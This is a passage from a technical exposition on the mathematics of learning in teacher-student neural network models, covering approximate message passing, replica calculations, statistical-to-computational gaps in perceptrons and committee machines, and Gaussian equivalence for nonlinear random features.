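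| V | Slope of the denoiser, which is also the Onsager coefficient | 1/(λ + V̂) |
| m | Overlap of the current weights with the teacher | ρm̂/(λ + V̂) |
| q | Squared length of the current weights, divided by d | (ρm̂² + q̂)/(λ + V̂)² |

The last column is exactly the loop from the replica calculation. The hatted variables were only bookkeeping devices there, but here they are the signal and noise in a quantity we can compute from the data.

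Because the equations match, the loop's steps are also meaningful before it converges. With ρ = 1, label noise of variance Δ = 0.1, α = 2 and λ = 0.1, the excess error starts at 1, falls to 0.46, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.11 in the first four steps, and converges to the replica answer of 0.084. Dividing b_j by m̂ gives w*_j plus noise of variance E/α, which falls from 0.55 to 0.09. A lower test error reduces the noise on each weight, which lowers the test error further.

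Cui shows that the message-passing and replica equations match for a broad class of networks with a few hidden neurons and general losses, where the overlaps are small matrices. The message-passing derivation assumes that incoming messages are independent, so it is heuristic, like the replica derivation, but its assumptions don't involve copies or the limit s → 0.

### The Bayes-optimal denoiser

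We can use a denoiser other than the one that comes from a squared penalty. Since b_j is a noisy measurement of w*_j, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean of w*_j given b_j. We can compute it if we know the distribution of the teacher's weights. For Gaussian weights of variance ρ, the posterior mean is b_j/(1/ρ + A). For weights that are ±1 with equal probability, it is tanh(b_j).

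The Bayesian version of line 2 likewise replaces the minimiser z_i with the posterior mean of the pre-activation, given the label and a Gaussian prior with mean ω_i and variance V. If the label noise is Gaussian with variance Δ, this gives f_i = (y_i − ω_i)/(Δ + V). If the teacher weights are also Gaussian, the result is again ridge regression with the best penalty.

The Nishimori identity now holds at every step, so m = q and m̂ = q̂ = V̂. For the Gaussian case, state evolution shrinks to

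q̂ = α/(Δ + ρ − q), then q = ρ²q̂/(1 + ρq̂).

At α = 2, ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this converges to q = 0.916, the same value the replica formulas give. Other teachers can give several fixed points, and then the algorithm may not reach the Bayes-optimal error.

With ±1 weights, using sign(b_j) as the denoiser makes every estimate an allowed value, but AMP then fails. The Onsager coefficient is usually computed as the average slope of the denoiser, and the sign function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the Onsager correction disappears.

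Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu (2026), in *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers*, show that the recipe omits a term for each jump, equal to the jump's height times the probability density of the denoiser's input at the jump. For ±1 weights measured with noise of standard deviation 1, the correct coefficient is 0.48. They prove that state evolution holds with these terms included, for Gaussian matrices and denoisers with finitely many jumps.

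Replacing the jump with a steep ramp is a less reliable fix. Ranasinghe and colleagues point out that, at any fixed size, no inputs usually fall on a steep enough ramp, so the algorithm behaves as it did without the correction.

### An estimator and a proof technique

As a practical estimator, AMP is most useful for the Bayesian student. Computing a posterior mean directly requires integrating over d weights, and AMP replaces this with a modest number of matrix multiplications. AMP is less useful for a convex loss, since standard solvers find the minimiser and are more robust.

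For convex losses, AMP matters more as a mathematical device. Suppose the iteration has stopped changing. Lines 1 and 2 then give z_i = x_i·ŵ/√d, so z_i is the student's actual prediction, and the condition for the minimum in line 2 gives f_i = −ℓ′(y_i, z_i), where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. Substituting this into lines 3 and 4 leaves

Σ_i x_ij ℓ′(y_i, z_i)/√d + λŵ_j = 0,

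which is the statement that the gradient of the training loss is zero. For a convex loss with a squared penalty, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at the same point, so state evolution gives the test error of the trained network.

This argument has a gap, because state evolution holds for a fixed number of steps as d grows, while the iterates reach the fixed point only in the limit of infinitely many steps. To close the gap, one has to show that the iterates converge. State evolution can be used for this too, because it tracks the overlap between iterates at different steps.

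For ridge regression, once V has converged, each step multiplies the squared change in the weights by αV²/(1 + V)², the same factor as in the replica stability condition. This factor is 0.42 at α = 2 and λ = 0.1, so the changes shrink quickly. The gradient then becomes small, and because the loss has curvature at least λ in every direction, the weights are close to the minimiser.

For a non-convex loss, the calculation still shows that AMP can stop only where the gradient is zero, but that point isn't necessarily the global minimum. Cui notes that some solutions of the replica equations may describe zero-gradient points other than the global minimum.

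### Which inputs state evolution covers

Montanari credits the standard proof for Gaussian inputs to Bayati and Montanari and to Javanmard and Montanari, who built on Bolthausen. After several steps, the iterates determine some projections of X. The proof relies on the rest of X still being Gaussian and independent of these projections, so that the next step can treat it as fresh data. *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition* (Dwivedi and Kim, 2026) proves that, among matrices with independent entries of equal variance, only Gaussian ones have this independence for all projections. An earlier attempt to extend the argument directly to non-Gaussian entries therefore fails.

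The conclusion still holds, although the argument fails. Dwivedi and Kim prove state evolution for independent, identically distributed entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. They cut off the rare large entries and then compare the matrix with a Gaussian one by replacing entries step by step. The entries may have different distributions under a slightly stronger, uniform version of the moment condition. Earlier theorems mostly needed much thinner tails, whereas this one covers, for example, a power-law distribution whose fifth moment is infinite. It requires smooth denoisers and a fixed number of steps. If the fourth moment is infinite, they can still show that the first output estimate is Gaussian, but they draw no conclusion about later steps, which reuse the matrix.

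Equal variances matter more than the shape of the distribution. Dwivedi and Kim consider a data matrix in which half the rows have variance c₁ and the other half c₂, with an average of 1. Here the rows are training inputs, so half the inputs are larger than the others. The first output estimates then follow a mixture of two Gaussians instead of one, so the standard recursion is wrong from the first step. A correct recursion has to account for the different variances.

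Inputs with correlated coordinates need another change. One can write such an input as x = Σ^{1/2}g, where Σ is the covariance and g has independent entries, and move Σ^{1/2} into the denoiser. The denoiser then acts on all the weights jointly instead of on each one separately. For Gaussian g, state evolution still holds under fairly general conditions.

State evolution can fail for non-Gaussian g. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (Lovig, Wang and Fan, 2025) shows this with a denoiser that sets a single weight to a value of order √d. One column of the data matrix then dominates the predictions, so they depend on the distribution of that column's entries. The paper also proves that this does not happen for several common kinds of denoiser, including those that arise from sufficiently generic correlations. In a simulation with d = 22,500 and n = 0.95d,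 a denoiser that smooths over neighbouring coordinates gave nearly identical errors for Gaussian and ±1 entries, and both matched state evolution.

Montanari also mentions proofs for some matrices with dependent entries, namely those whose distribution does not change under rotations, provided that one changes the Onsager coefficients.

### When the iteration diverges

State evolution can also mislead about whether AMP converges on a real data set. For ridge regression, we can follow the iteration separately along each eigenvector of XᵀX/d. With r = V/(1 + V), it converges along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ if

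μr < (1 + r)(1 + αr).

At α = 2 and λ = 0.1, μ must therefore be below 6.10. The largest eigenvalue for independent Gaussian inputs is (1 + √2)² = 5.83, so the iteration converges, though this value is close to the limit.

Adding 0.1 to every coordinate of every input is a small shift compared with their standard deviation of 1, but with n = 2,000 samples it creates an eigenvalue above 20, and AMP diverges. Raw images have a much larger shift because pixel intensities are never negative. The usual remedies are to subtract the mean and to move only part of the way to each new estimate, which is known as damping. Rangan, Schniter, Fletcher and Sarkar analysed AMP's convergence for arbitrary matrices in 2019. The ridge solution still exists for the shifted inputs, and gradient descent with a small enough step size finds it.

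## When do message passing and the replica method give different answers?

State evolution and the replica method lead to the same equations, but these equations can have several solutions. The replica method uses the solution with the largest free entropy, while AMP ends at the first solution it reaches from its starting point. For a Bayesian student, the replica solution gives the lowest error any method can achieve, so AMP's error is above that minimum when the two solutions differ.

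### Two peaks in the free entropy

Take a single-layer teacher with ρ = 1 and a student who knows the distribution of the teacher's weights. Only the overlap q is unknown, and q = 1 means that the student has recovered the teacher. Let Z be the probability that the student's prior assigns to the observed labels. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that (log Z)/d converges to the highest point of a curve over q. The height of the curve at q is the smallest value over q̂ of

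ψ(q̂) + αΨ(q) − q q̂/2.

ψ is the free entropy of estimating a single unknown weight w* from the observation q̂w* + √q̂·g, where g is Gaussian noise. Ψ is the average log-probability of one label given a part of the pre-activation with variance q.

At a peak of the curve the derivatives are zero, which gives q̂ = 2αΨ′(q) and q = 2ψ′(q̂). These are the state evolution equations with the step indices removed, so AMP can converge only to points where the curve is flat.

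Both right-hand sides increase with their arguments, because better weight estimates make the labels more informative and more informative labels improve the weight estimates. One full step therefore maps q to G(q), where G is an increasing function. AMP starts at q = 0. Let q₁ be the smallest solution. For any q below q₁, G(q) is at most G(q₁) = q₁, so AMP climbs towards q₁ and never passes it, even if there is a higher peak at a larger q.

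In a typical problem with two peaks, the curve has only one peak when there is little data, at small q. As α grows, a second peak appears at larger q, but it is lower, so nothing changes for either method. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) notes that this point has no significant consequences for algorithms. At a larger value, α_IT, the second peak becomes the higher one and the Bayes-optimal error jumps down. AMP stays at the first peak until that peak disappears, at α_AMP. Physicists call this point the spinodal, and they compare AMP staying at the lower peak to water remaining liquid below its freezing point.

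The interval between α_IT and α_AMP is the hard phase. There, the data contain enough information to estimate the teacher more accurately than AMP does, but no known efficient algorithm closes this gap in the standard examples.

Many problems have no hard phase. Barbier and colleagues found only one solution at every α for a perceptron whose teacher weights are zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. AMP is therefore Bayes-optimal at every α in this problem.

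### The perceptron with ±1 weights

Now let the teacher's weights be ±1 with equal probability and let the label be sign(ν), without noise. The student's weights are also restricted to ±1, so there are 2^d candidate weight vectors. Z is the fraction of them that reproduce every training label, so (log Z)/d + log 2 is the logarithm of the number of such vectors, divided by d.

The teacher always fits the labels and is the only candidate at q = 1, so the curve has height −log 2 there for every α. This point is a peak however little data there is. The left-hand peak starts at height 0 when α = 0, since all candidates fit when there are no labels, and sinks as α grows and fewer candidates fit. The Bayes-optimal error jumps to zero when the left-hand peak drops below −log 2.

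This cannot happen before α = 1, because the student needs d log 2 of information in total and each binary label carries at most log 2. It happens after α = 1 because a student that has learned something can partly predict the next label, which then carries less than log 2.

For this problem the two equations are

q̂ = α/(1−q) · E[ φ(u)² / (Φ(u)Φ(−u)) ] with u = √(q/(1−q))·ξ,

q = E tanh(q̂ + √q̂·ξ),

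where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian ξ. The second line is the tanh denoiser for ±1 weights, averaged over the signal and noise in b_j. Iterating from q = 0 gives the overlap at which AMP stops, and the share of inputs it misclassifies is arccos(√q)/π.

| α | Overlap q where AMP stops | AMP error | Height of the left-hand peak above the teacher's | Bayes-optimal error |
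|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 23.1% | 0.106 | 23.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 19.5% | 0.018 | 19.5% |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | 17.5% | −0.021 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.79 | 15.2% | −0.056 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | No left-hand peak | 0 |

At α = 1 and d = 1,000, about e^106 (10^46) weight vectors fit all the labels. At α = 1.3, the teacher is almost certainly the only one that does, yet AMP misclassifies 17.5% of new inputs.

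AMP falls short because of its starting point. At α = 1.4 the dip between the peaks lies near q = 0.95, and AMP would recover the teacher exactly if its first estimate had a larger overlap than that.

Györgyi used the replica method in 1990 to predict the jump to zero error. Barbier and colleagues made the prediction rigorous and put the jump at α_IT ≈ 1.249, while *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) gives 1.245, as does solving the equations above numerically. The older proof that the teacher is the only consistent perceptron at α = 2.0821 therefore used far more data than necessary.

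AMP reaches zero error only when α reaches α_AMP ≈ 1.493. Just below this threshold, its error is still about 10%. For d = 1,000, the hard phase runs from roughly 1,245 to 1,493 samples.

Barbier and colleagues point out that an early replica paper had already found that the left-hand peak disappears at α = 1.493, but had given this no algorithmic meaning. Another early paper argued that misleading states survive until at least α = 1.628, and speculated that methods based on Gibbs sampling would fail up to that point. AMP succeeds at a smaller α, so the speculation would be too pessimistic for efficient algorithms in general.

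### When AMP learns nothing at all

If the label depends only on |ν|, so that w* and −w* fit equally well, the point q = 0 is itself a solution, and AMP may never leave it. Barbier and colleagues give the condition for AMP to stay there. With ρ = 1 it reads

α · E[ (E[ν² | y] − 1)² ] < 1.

The inner expectation measures how much information a label gives about the size of the pre-activation. For y = |ν|, the label determines ν², so the average is E(ν² − 1)² = 2 and AMP learns nothing about the teacher below α = 1/2. With Gaussian teacher weights, the data determine the teacher once α reaches 1, but AMP recovers it only once α reaches about 1.128.

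The gap is wider for a binary version, in which the weights are ±1 and the label indicates whether |ν| exceeds 0.6745, which it does half the time. The data determine the teacher once α reaches 1, the lowest value the counting argument permits. AMP does no better than chance until α = 1.36 and recovers the teacher only once α reaches 1.566. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this rule. It learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably more samples and many more iterations than AMP.

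### Two hidden neurons and specialisation

A committee machine is a two-layer network in which every hidden neuron has an equal vote. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, studied the version with labels

y = sign( Σ_l sign(w_l·x/√d) ),

where the sum runs over k hidden neurons. The student knows the architecture and the weight distribution and has to learn the kd weights of the first layer.

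The overlap is now a k × k matrix whose entry (l, l′) compares teacher neuron l with student neuron l′. Since the hidden neurons are interchangeable, the matrix should have one value everywhere on the diagonal and one value everywhere off it. If the two values are equal, every student neuron resembles all the teacher neurons equally, and the student computes with k copies of the same neuron. If the diagonal value is larger, each student neuron has aligned with one teacher neuron. The specialisation transition is the change between these two states.

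Swapping two teacher neurons leaves every label unchanged, so with little data the student does best by learning only what the neurons have in common. Specialisation also requires a nonlinear activation. If the hidden neurons were linear, the labels would depend only on the sum of their weight vectors, and no amount of data could separate the individual vectors.

For k = 2 and Gaussian weights, specialisation begins continuously at α ≈ 2.04. There is no second peak where AMP could get stuck, so it reaches the Bayes-optimal error. Aubin and colleagues ran AMP at d = 10,000, and the results agreed very closely with state evolution.

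With two hidden neurons and ±1 weights, the replica method predicts that the Bayes-optimal error jumps straight to zero at α ≈ 1.54, but the error of AMP jumps to zero only at α ≈ 1.99. This hard phase is wider than for the single-layer perceptron, even though AMP starts to specialise, meaning that it distinguishes the two hidden neurons, at α ≈ 1.58, soon after the phase begins.

### Many hidden neurons

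Aubin and colleagues also solved the case of large k with Gaussian weights, where d goes to infinity first and then k. The natural measure of data is then α/k = n/(kd), the number of samples per weight. A specialised peak appears at α/k = 7.17 and becomes the highest at 7.65. Beyond 7.65, the Bayes-optimal error falls roughly as 1.25/(α/k).

AMP's error stays on a plateau at 0.28. Aubin and colleagues analysed the formula further and concluded that AMP does not reach the optimal error while α is of lower order than k². For k = 100 and d = 10,000, the optimal student needs about 7.65 million samples to specialise, while AMP needs on the order of k²d, which is 100 million times an unknown constant.

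The plateau occurs because an unspecialised student learns only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. With many samples it learns that sum exactly, but for large k the teacher's vote count Σ sign(ν_l) and the sum Σ ν_l are jointly Gaussian with correlation √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so the sign of Σ ν_l still differs from the label on 20.6% of inputs. The paper's value of 0.28 is larger because it is half the mean squared error of the averaged prediction. For ±1 labels, this equals the error rate of a single student drawn from the posterior, arccos(2/π)/π ≈ 0.28.

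A 2026 paper gives a reason why wide committees are so hard for AMP. Consider a network with real-valued output (1/√k) Σ σ(ν_l) and a little noise. From the point of view of one neuron, the other k − 1 neurons add up to something that looks like Gaussian noise, so the neuron contributes a signal of relative strength 1/k. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, show that what matters is how fast an algorithm's performance deteriorates as the signal weakens. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β⋆ as the smallest whole number β for which

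E[ σ(z)^β (z² − 1) ] ≠ 0, with z a standard Gaussian.

For ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, the expectation is already non-zero at β = 1. For tanh, it is zero at β = 1 because tanh is odd, but non-zero at β = 2.

Defilippis and colleagues prove that for even activations AMP specialises only when α is of order k^β⋆. For other activations, they use a non-rigorous large-k expansion to predict that AMP specialises at order k if β⋆ = 1, and otherwise remains unspecialised at least for α of lower order than k^(3/2). The optimal student specialises at order k in every case, at no more than about one sample per weight. By this account, the two thresholds are of the same order in k for a ReLU network, though their constants may differ, whereas for a tanh network the gap between them grows with the width.

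### Loss minimisers and gradient descent

For a student that minimises a loss, hidden neurons make the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not reach the minimum that the replica formula describes.

Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, for networks whose number of hidden neurons k is large but much smaller than the input dimension d. The student has the same architecture and output weights as the teacher. The theory assumes replica symmetry and takes d to infinity before k becomes large, with the number of samples per trainable weight fixed. The simulations used k = 10 and d = 500, so each student had 5,000 trainable weights.

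For regression with squared loss and weight decay, the replica equations have up to three kinds of solution. In the permutation-symmetric solution, no student neuron aligns more with one teacher neuron than with another. In the specialised solution, student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. In the memorisation solution, students sampled for the same training set resemble one another neuron by neuron, but none of their neurons align with the teacher's. With a quadratic activation and the chosen temperature, only the symmetric solution exists below about 0.7 samples per weight. Above that, all three exist and the specialised one has the largest free entropy.

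Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared the theory with full-batch gradient descent from random weights and with Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics adds noise to gradient descent so that, if it runs long enough, it samples from the Gibbs distribution. They started Langevin runs both from random weights and from weights close to the teacher's.

At moderate temperature, specialisation is continuous in ReLU networks and abrupt in networks with the erf activation, a smooth S-shaped function like tanh. This fits the exponent of Defilippis and colleagues, which is 1 for ReLU and 2 for erf. Near zero temperature, where the Gibbs distribution concentrates on loss minimisers, both transitions are abrupt, and the typical minimiser below the transition memorises the training data.

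Gradient descent from random weights reproduced the error of the memorising solution there, although it is not guaranteed to find the lowest minimum. With enough data, it also reproduced the error of the specialised solution. It switched between the two at about 2.3 samples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf, well above the predicted transitions. On these noiseless problems, the Bayes-optimal error is zero from one sample per weight. In the simulated network, the optimal student therefore needs 5,000 samples to reach zero error, while gradient descent needs roughly 11,500 to 12,500 to switch to the specialised solution.

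So the replica equations predicted the error levels that gradient descent can reach, but not the amount of data at which it switches between them. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that unusual configurations attract gradient descent, and that a theory of the delay for Langevin dynamics may need replica symmetry breaking. The evidence on the switching points is thin, since each curve comes from one data set and one gradient-descent run per point. Some Langevin runs that started near the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal error, which is impossible for large systems at equilibrium. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the starting point and to runs too short to remove its influence.

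The theory also gives the best weight decay, which depends on α, unlike in ridge regression on Gaussian labels, where the best penalty is the same for every α. With an erf network and little data, strong weight decay is best because it keeps the student permutation-symmetric and prevents harmful memorisation. Once there is enough data for specialisation, the best penalty drops abruptly. It is then weak enough to let the neurons align with the teacher's but strong enough to keep the student out of the memorising state.

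The agreement is closer for a tree committee machine, in which each hidden neuron sees its own separate block of inputs. In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) trained students with d = 2,000 and k = 20 by gradient descent on the squared loss and averaged over 20 runs. In regression, the replica-symmetric formula matched the simulations well even though the loss is not convex. In classification with weak weight decay, replica symmetry breaks in an intermediate range of α, and the error drops sharply above that range. They approximated the broken phase with two overlap values instead of Parisi's function, and the result still agreed well with gradient descent.

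In a tree network, the neurons are distinct from the start because they have separate inputs, so the student doesn't have to learn which neuron is which. That may be why gradient descent follows the theory more closely than in the fully connected network.

### Is AMP the limit of efficient algorithms?

Much of the literature treats α_AMP as the point where learning becomes feasible in practice. This is a conjecture about all fast algorithms, and it rests partly on the fact that researchers have not found one that beats AMP. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that outperforms AMP in the hard phase of their setting and tended to believe that none exists. Defilippis and colleagues recall a theorem that AMP is optimal among first-order iterative methods, a narrower class of algorithms that alternate multiplication by the data matrix with simple nonlinear functions. This class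 includes gradient descent with a fixed number of steps.

Recent work on polynomials covers a much broader class. It concerns the spiked Wigner model, in which the student observes a symmetric d × d matrix

Y = θθᵀ/√d + noise

and has to estimate θθᵀ, or θ itself, where θ has independent entries from a known distribution. Here each step of state evolution is exactly a gradient-descent step on the replica potential, which is the free entropy curve turned upside down. AMP therefore goes downhill to the first flat point. If θ has few non-zero entries, that point may not be the lowest one, and the model then has a hard phase.

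A low-degree estimator is a polynomial in the entries of Y whose coefficients are optimized for the model. Researchers use polynomials of degree about log d as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms. More generally, a common heuristic equates degree D with a running time of about d^D.

Montanari and Wein showed that no polynomial of constant degree beats AMP when the entries of θ have a non-zero mean. *Almost Sharp Equivalence Between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (Li, 2026) extended this to degrees growing more slowly than d^(1/60). *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (Fu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) then proved it for every degree that grows more slowly than d, including for zero-mean signals. This last theorem requires the potential to have non-zero curvature where AMP stops, which is true at almost every signal strength.

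Fu and colleagues also show that this range of degrees is the best possible. Polynomials of degree about log d can get arbitrarily close to AMP's error, and under mild conditions polynomials of degree proportional to d can get arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal error. By the heuristic, beating AMP in this model would take time nearly exponential in d.

That is strong evidence, but only about one model, which has no hidden neurons. Fu and colleagues believe their approach may extend to other models, but neither theorem applies to the ±1 perceptron or to committee machines. The heuristic linking degree to running time is unproved, and Fu and colleagues note that it fails for some models.

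Known counterexamples rule out the conjecture in its most general form. In tensor PCA, the student must recover a hidden vector from a noisy array with three or more indices, built from that vector. Low-degree polynomials beat AMP on this problem, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Because the problem is noisy, AMP's failure does not come from an artificial lack of noise.

Other counterexamples do depend on exact data. In planted XOR-SAT, each equation gives the parity of a few binary unknowns. A message-passing algorithm without prior information learns nothing about the unknowns, no matter how many equations it has, but Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) uses this example to reject the idea that the spinodal stops every polynomial-time algorithm. But ordinary elimination fails if even a small fraction of the equations are wrong.

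Lattice methods do something similar for the labels y = |ν|. Given d + 1 inputs, the last is a linear combination of the others with known coefficients c_i. The pre-activations obey the same relation, so the last label equals Σ ±c_i y_i with unknown signs. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm finds small whole-number relations between real numbers, and it finds these signs if the data are given to enough digits. The teacher's weights then follow from linear equations. Song, Zadik and Bruna showed in 2021 that this works with d + 1 samples, so α can be arbitrarily close to 1, while AMP needs α = 1.128. The method works only if the noise is exponentially small in d.

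For the networks in this section, the conjecture is most credible when the labels contain noise. It can fail when labels are exact real numbers, as in many teacher–student experiments, including the noiseless regression runs of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues. The ±1 perceptron is an intermediate case because its labels are exact but carry only one bit each, which gives too few digits for the lattice method. Barbier and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm can recover the teacher between α_IT and α_AMP, and the theorems on the spiked Wigner model do not settle this question.

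## What does Gaussian equivalence say about a nonlinear activation?

The hard phases of the previous section came from students that had to learn their hidden neurons. A simpler student keeps its first layer fixed and trains only the output weights, so its loss can be convex, but the nonlinearity between the layers causes a different difficulty. Take p feature vectors f_1, …, f_p, each of length √d, and let F be the d × p matrix with these columns. The student computes the pre-activations u_j = f_j·x/√d and the features φ_j = σ(u_j), and outputs

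ω = (1/√p) Σ_j w_j φ_j.

The earlier calculations needed ω to be Gaussian, which held because ω was linear in x. With a nonlinear activation σ, ω is no longer linear. If σ is the sign function, every feature is +1 or −1. The features are also dependent, because with d = 1,000 and p = 2,000 they are 2,000 functions of the same 1,000 numbers. The committee machine had the same nonlinearity, but its few pre-activations were jointly Gaussian and could be described by a small overlap matrix. Here that matrix would grow with d.

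Gaussian equivalence is the claim that, when n, d and p are large and in proportion, one can replace each feature by a linear function of x plus independent Gaussian noise without changing the training or test error. Three numbers computed from σ determine the replacement.

### A constant, a slope and a remainder

In least squares on sign labels, the nonlinear part of the label acted as noise. Gaussian equivalence treats the nonlinear part of the activation the same way.

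The natural tool is the Hermite polynomials. To construct them, take the powers 1, z, z², z³, … of a standard Gaussian z and subtract from each its best approximation by the lower ones. This gives He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z. Two different Hermite polynomials have E He_i(z) He_j(z) = 0, and the average of He_k(z)² is k!. Any activation with finite E σ(z)² therefore has the expansion

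σ(z) = Σ_k (c_k/k!) He_k(z), with c_k = E[σ(z) He_k(z)].

The first two coefficients are the constants κ₀ and κ₁, and a third constant, κ⋆, collects everything else:

- κ₀ = E σ(z),
- κ₁ = E zσ(z),
- κ⋆² = Σ_{k≥2} c_k²/k! = E σ(z)² − κ₀² − κ₁².

κ₀ + κ₁z is the best linear approximation to σ(z) in mean square, and κ⋆ is the standard deviation of the error. Integration by parts shows that κ₁ also equals the average slope E σ′(z).

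For the sign function, κ₀ = 0 by symmetry and κ₁ = E|z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Since sign(z)² = 1, κ⋆² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. For ReLU, κ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Its slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so κ₁ = 1/2. Its mean square is also 1/2, so κ⋆² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091.

| Activation | κ₀ | κ₁ | κ⋆ | Share of the feature's variance that is linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 64% |
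| erf | 0 | 0.651 | 0.200 | 91% |
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 73% |
| Absolute value | 0.798 | 0 | 0.603 | 0% |

### The covariance of the features

Two pre-activations u_i and u_j are standard Gaussians with correlation r = f_i·f_j/d. To get the covariance of the features, we need the average of He_k(u_i) He_l(u_j). The function exp(tz − t²/2) equals Σ_k t^k He_k(z)/k!, and the average of exp(tu_i − t²/2) · exp(su_j − s²/2) is exp(tsr). Comparing powers of t and s shows that the average is k! r^k if k = l and zero otherwise. Therefore

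Cov(φ_i, φ_j) = κ₁² r + (c₂²/2) r² + (c₃²/6) r³ + …

On the diagonal r = 1, and the terms add up to κ₁² + κ⋆². Off the diagonal, randomly drawn feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, with r of order 1/√d. For d = 1,000 that is about 0.03, and r² is about 0.001. Keeping only the linear term off the diagonal gives

Cov(φ) ≈ κ₁² FᵀF/d + κ⋆² I.

We can check this for sign features, whose exact covariance is (2/π) arcsin(r). At r = 0.1 the exact value is 0.0638 and the linear term, (2/π)r, gives 0.0637. At r = 1 the exact value is 1 and the linear term gives 0.637. The difference, 0.363, is κ⋆².

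Dropping the r² terms needs some care because there are about p² of them and they are all positive. Their average value is 1/d, so together they add a variance of c₂²p/(2d) along the direction in which all the weights w_j are equal. The fluctuations around that average largely cancel. For ReLU with p = 2d, this adds 0.16 to a variance of 0.34. The extra variance arises because the average of many ReLU features depends on the length of x, which varies slightly between inputs. It affects only one of the p directions, and it is absent for odd activations such as sign and erf because c₂ = 0.

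### The equivalent noisy linear feature

The covariance above is also the covariance of a much simpler set of features,

φ̃_j = κ₀ + κ₁u_j + κ⋆z_j,

where the z_j are independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each input. The two sets of features have the same means. They also have exactly the same covariance with the input, E φ_j x = κ₁f_j/√d, and so with the teacher's pre-activation ν.

The real remainder, sign(u_j) − 0.798u_j, is a deterministic function of u_j. It acts like noise because it is uncorrelated with every linear function of x and almost uncorrelated with the remainders of the other features, so a weighted sum cannot combine p ∝ d of them into anything useful. For example, suppose a student tries to build the product x₁x₂ by choosing w_j = F_1j F_2j. Each feature contributes a little of x₁x₂ through its He₂ term, and the sum contains c₂(√p/d)·x₁x₂. This term vanishes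 when p is proportional to d, but not when p is proportional to d². *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the replacement can give wrong errors at the second scaling.

The absolute value is the extreme case because its κ₁ is zero. In the proportional limit, its features therefore act as a constant plus noise, and a student that uses them learns only a single-layer teacher's average label.

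With the replacement, the overlaps have explicit formulas again. Let s = Fw/√p, which has d entries. For activations with κ₀ = 0, the pair (ν, ω) has

- m = κ₁ s·w*/d,
- q = κ₁² ‖s‖²/d + κ⋆² ‖w‖²/p.

Gerace and colleagues use these covariances in their replica calculation. The student behaves like a single-layer student with weights κ₁s and added output noise that grows with the size of the trained weights. If κ₀ is nonzero, as for ReLU, every output also shifts by the constant κ₀ Σ_j w_j/√p.

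As an example, let p = 2d and ρ = 1, let the teacher output sign(ν), and give each sign feature the weight w_j = f_j·w*/√d, which is larger for features aligned with the teacher. Then m = κ₁√2 ≈ 1.13 and q = 1 + 2κ₁² ≈ 2.27, so the correlation is 0.748 and the student misclassifies 23.1% of fresh inputs. With linear features, κ₁ = 1 and κ⋆ = 0, and the same weights would give an error of 19.6%.

### Why matching covariances can be enough

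The noisy linear features match the real ones only in their means and covariances, and the distribution of a single feature is very different. The replacement can still work because the student uses the features only through the sum ω, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian if none of them dominates. On a fresh input, (ν, ω) is then a Gaussian pair with the covariances above, whether the student uses the real features or the noisy linear ones.

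*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proves a central limit theorem of this kind, with an explicit bound on the distance from a Gaussian. The bound involves c₂, and the paper notes that activations with non-zero c₂, such as ReLU, need stricter conditions than odd activations.

The Gaussian calculation can give the wrong error when one weight dominates. Suppose the student uses only the first sign feature, with weight √p, and the teacher's weights equal f_1. Then ω = sign(ν), so the student always agrees with a sign teacher, and its error is zero. But with m = 0.798 and q = 1 from the formulas above, the Gaussian calculation predicts an error of 20.6%.

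The squared error E(ν − ω)² is 0.40 under both calculations because it depends only on covariances. So for given weights, Gaussian equivalence requires much weaker assumptions about the features for squared error than for the rate of wrong signs.

Training complicates the equivalence because it makes the weights depend on the features of the training inputs. The equivalence may still hold, because the data enter the replica calculation only through the joint distribution of ν and the outputs ω_a of the copies on a single input. If this distribution is Gaussian with the right covariances, every later step is the same for the real and the replacement features.

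Gerace and colleagues call this the replicated Gaussian equivalence. They assume that the weights sampled from the Gibbs distribution satisfy a balance condition, under which certain sums of products of weights and entries of F stay of order one. They do not prove it, but they tested the consequence with sign features and logistic loss at d = 200, n = 3d and λ = 0.001. The simulated training loss and test error were the same for the real features and the noisy linear ones, and agreed with the replica formula.

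### Spectra, outputs and errors

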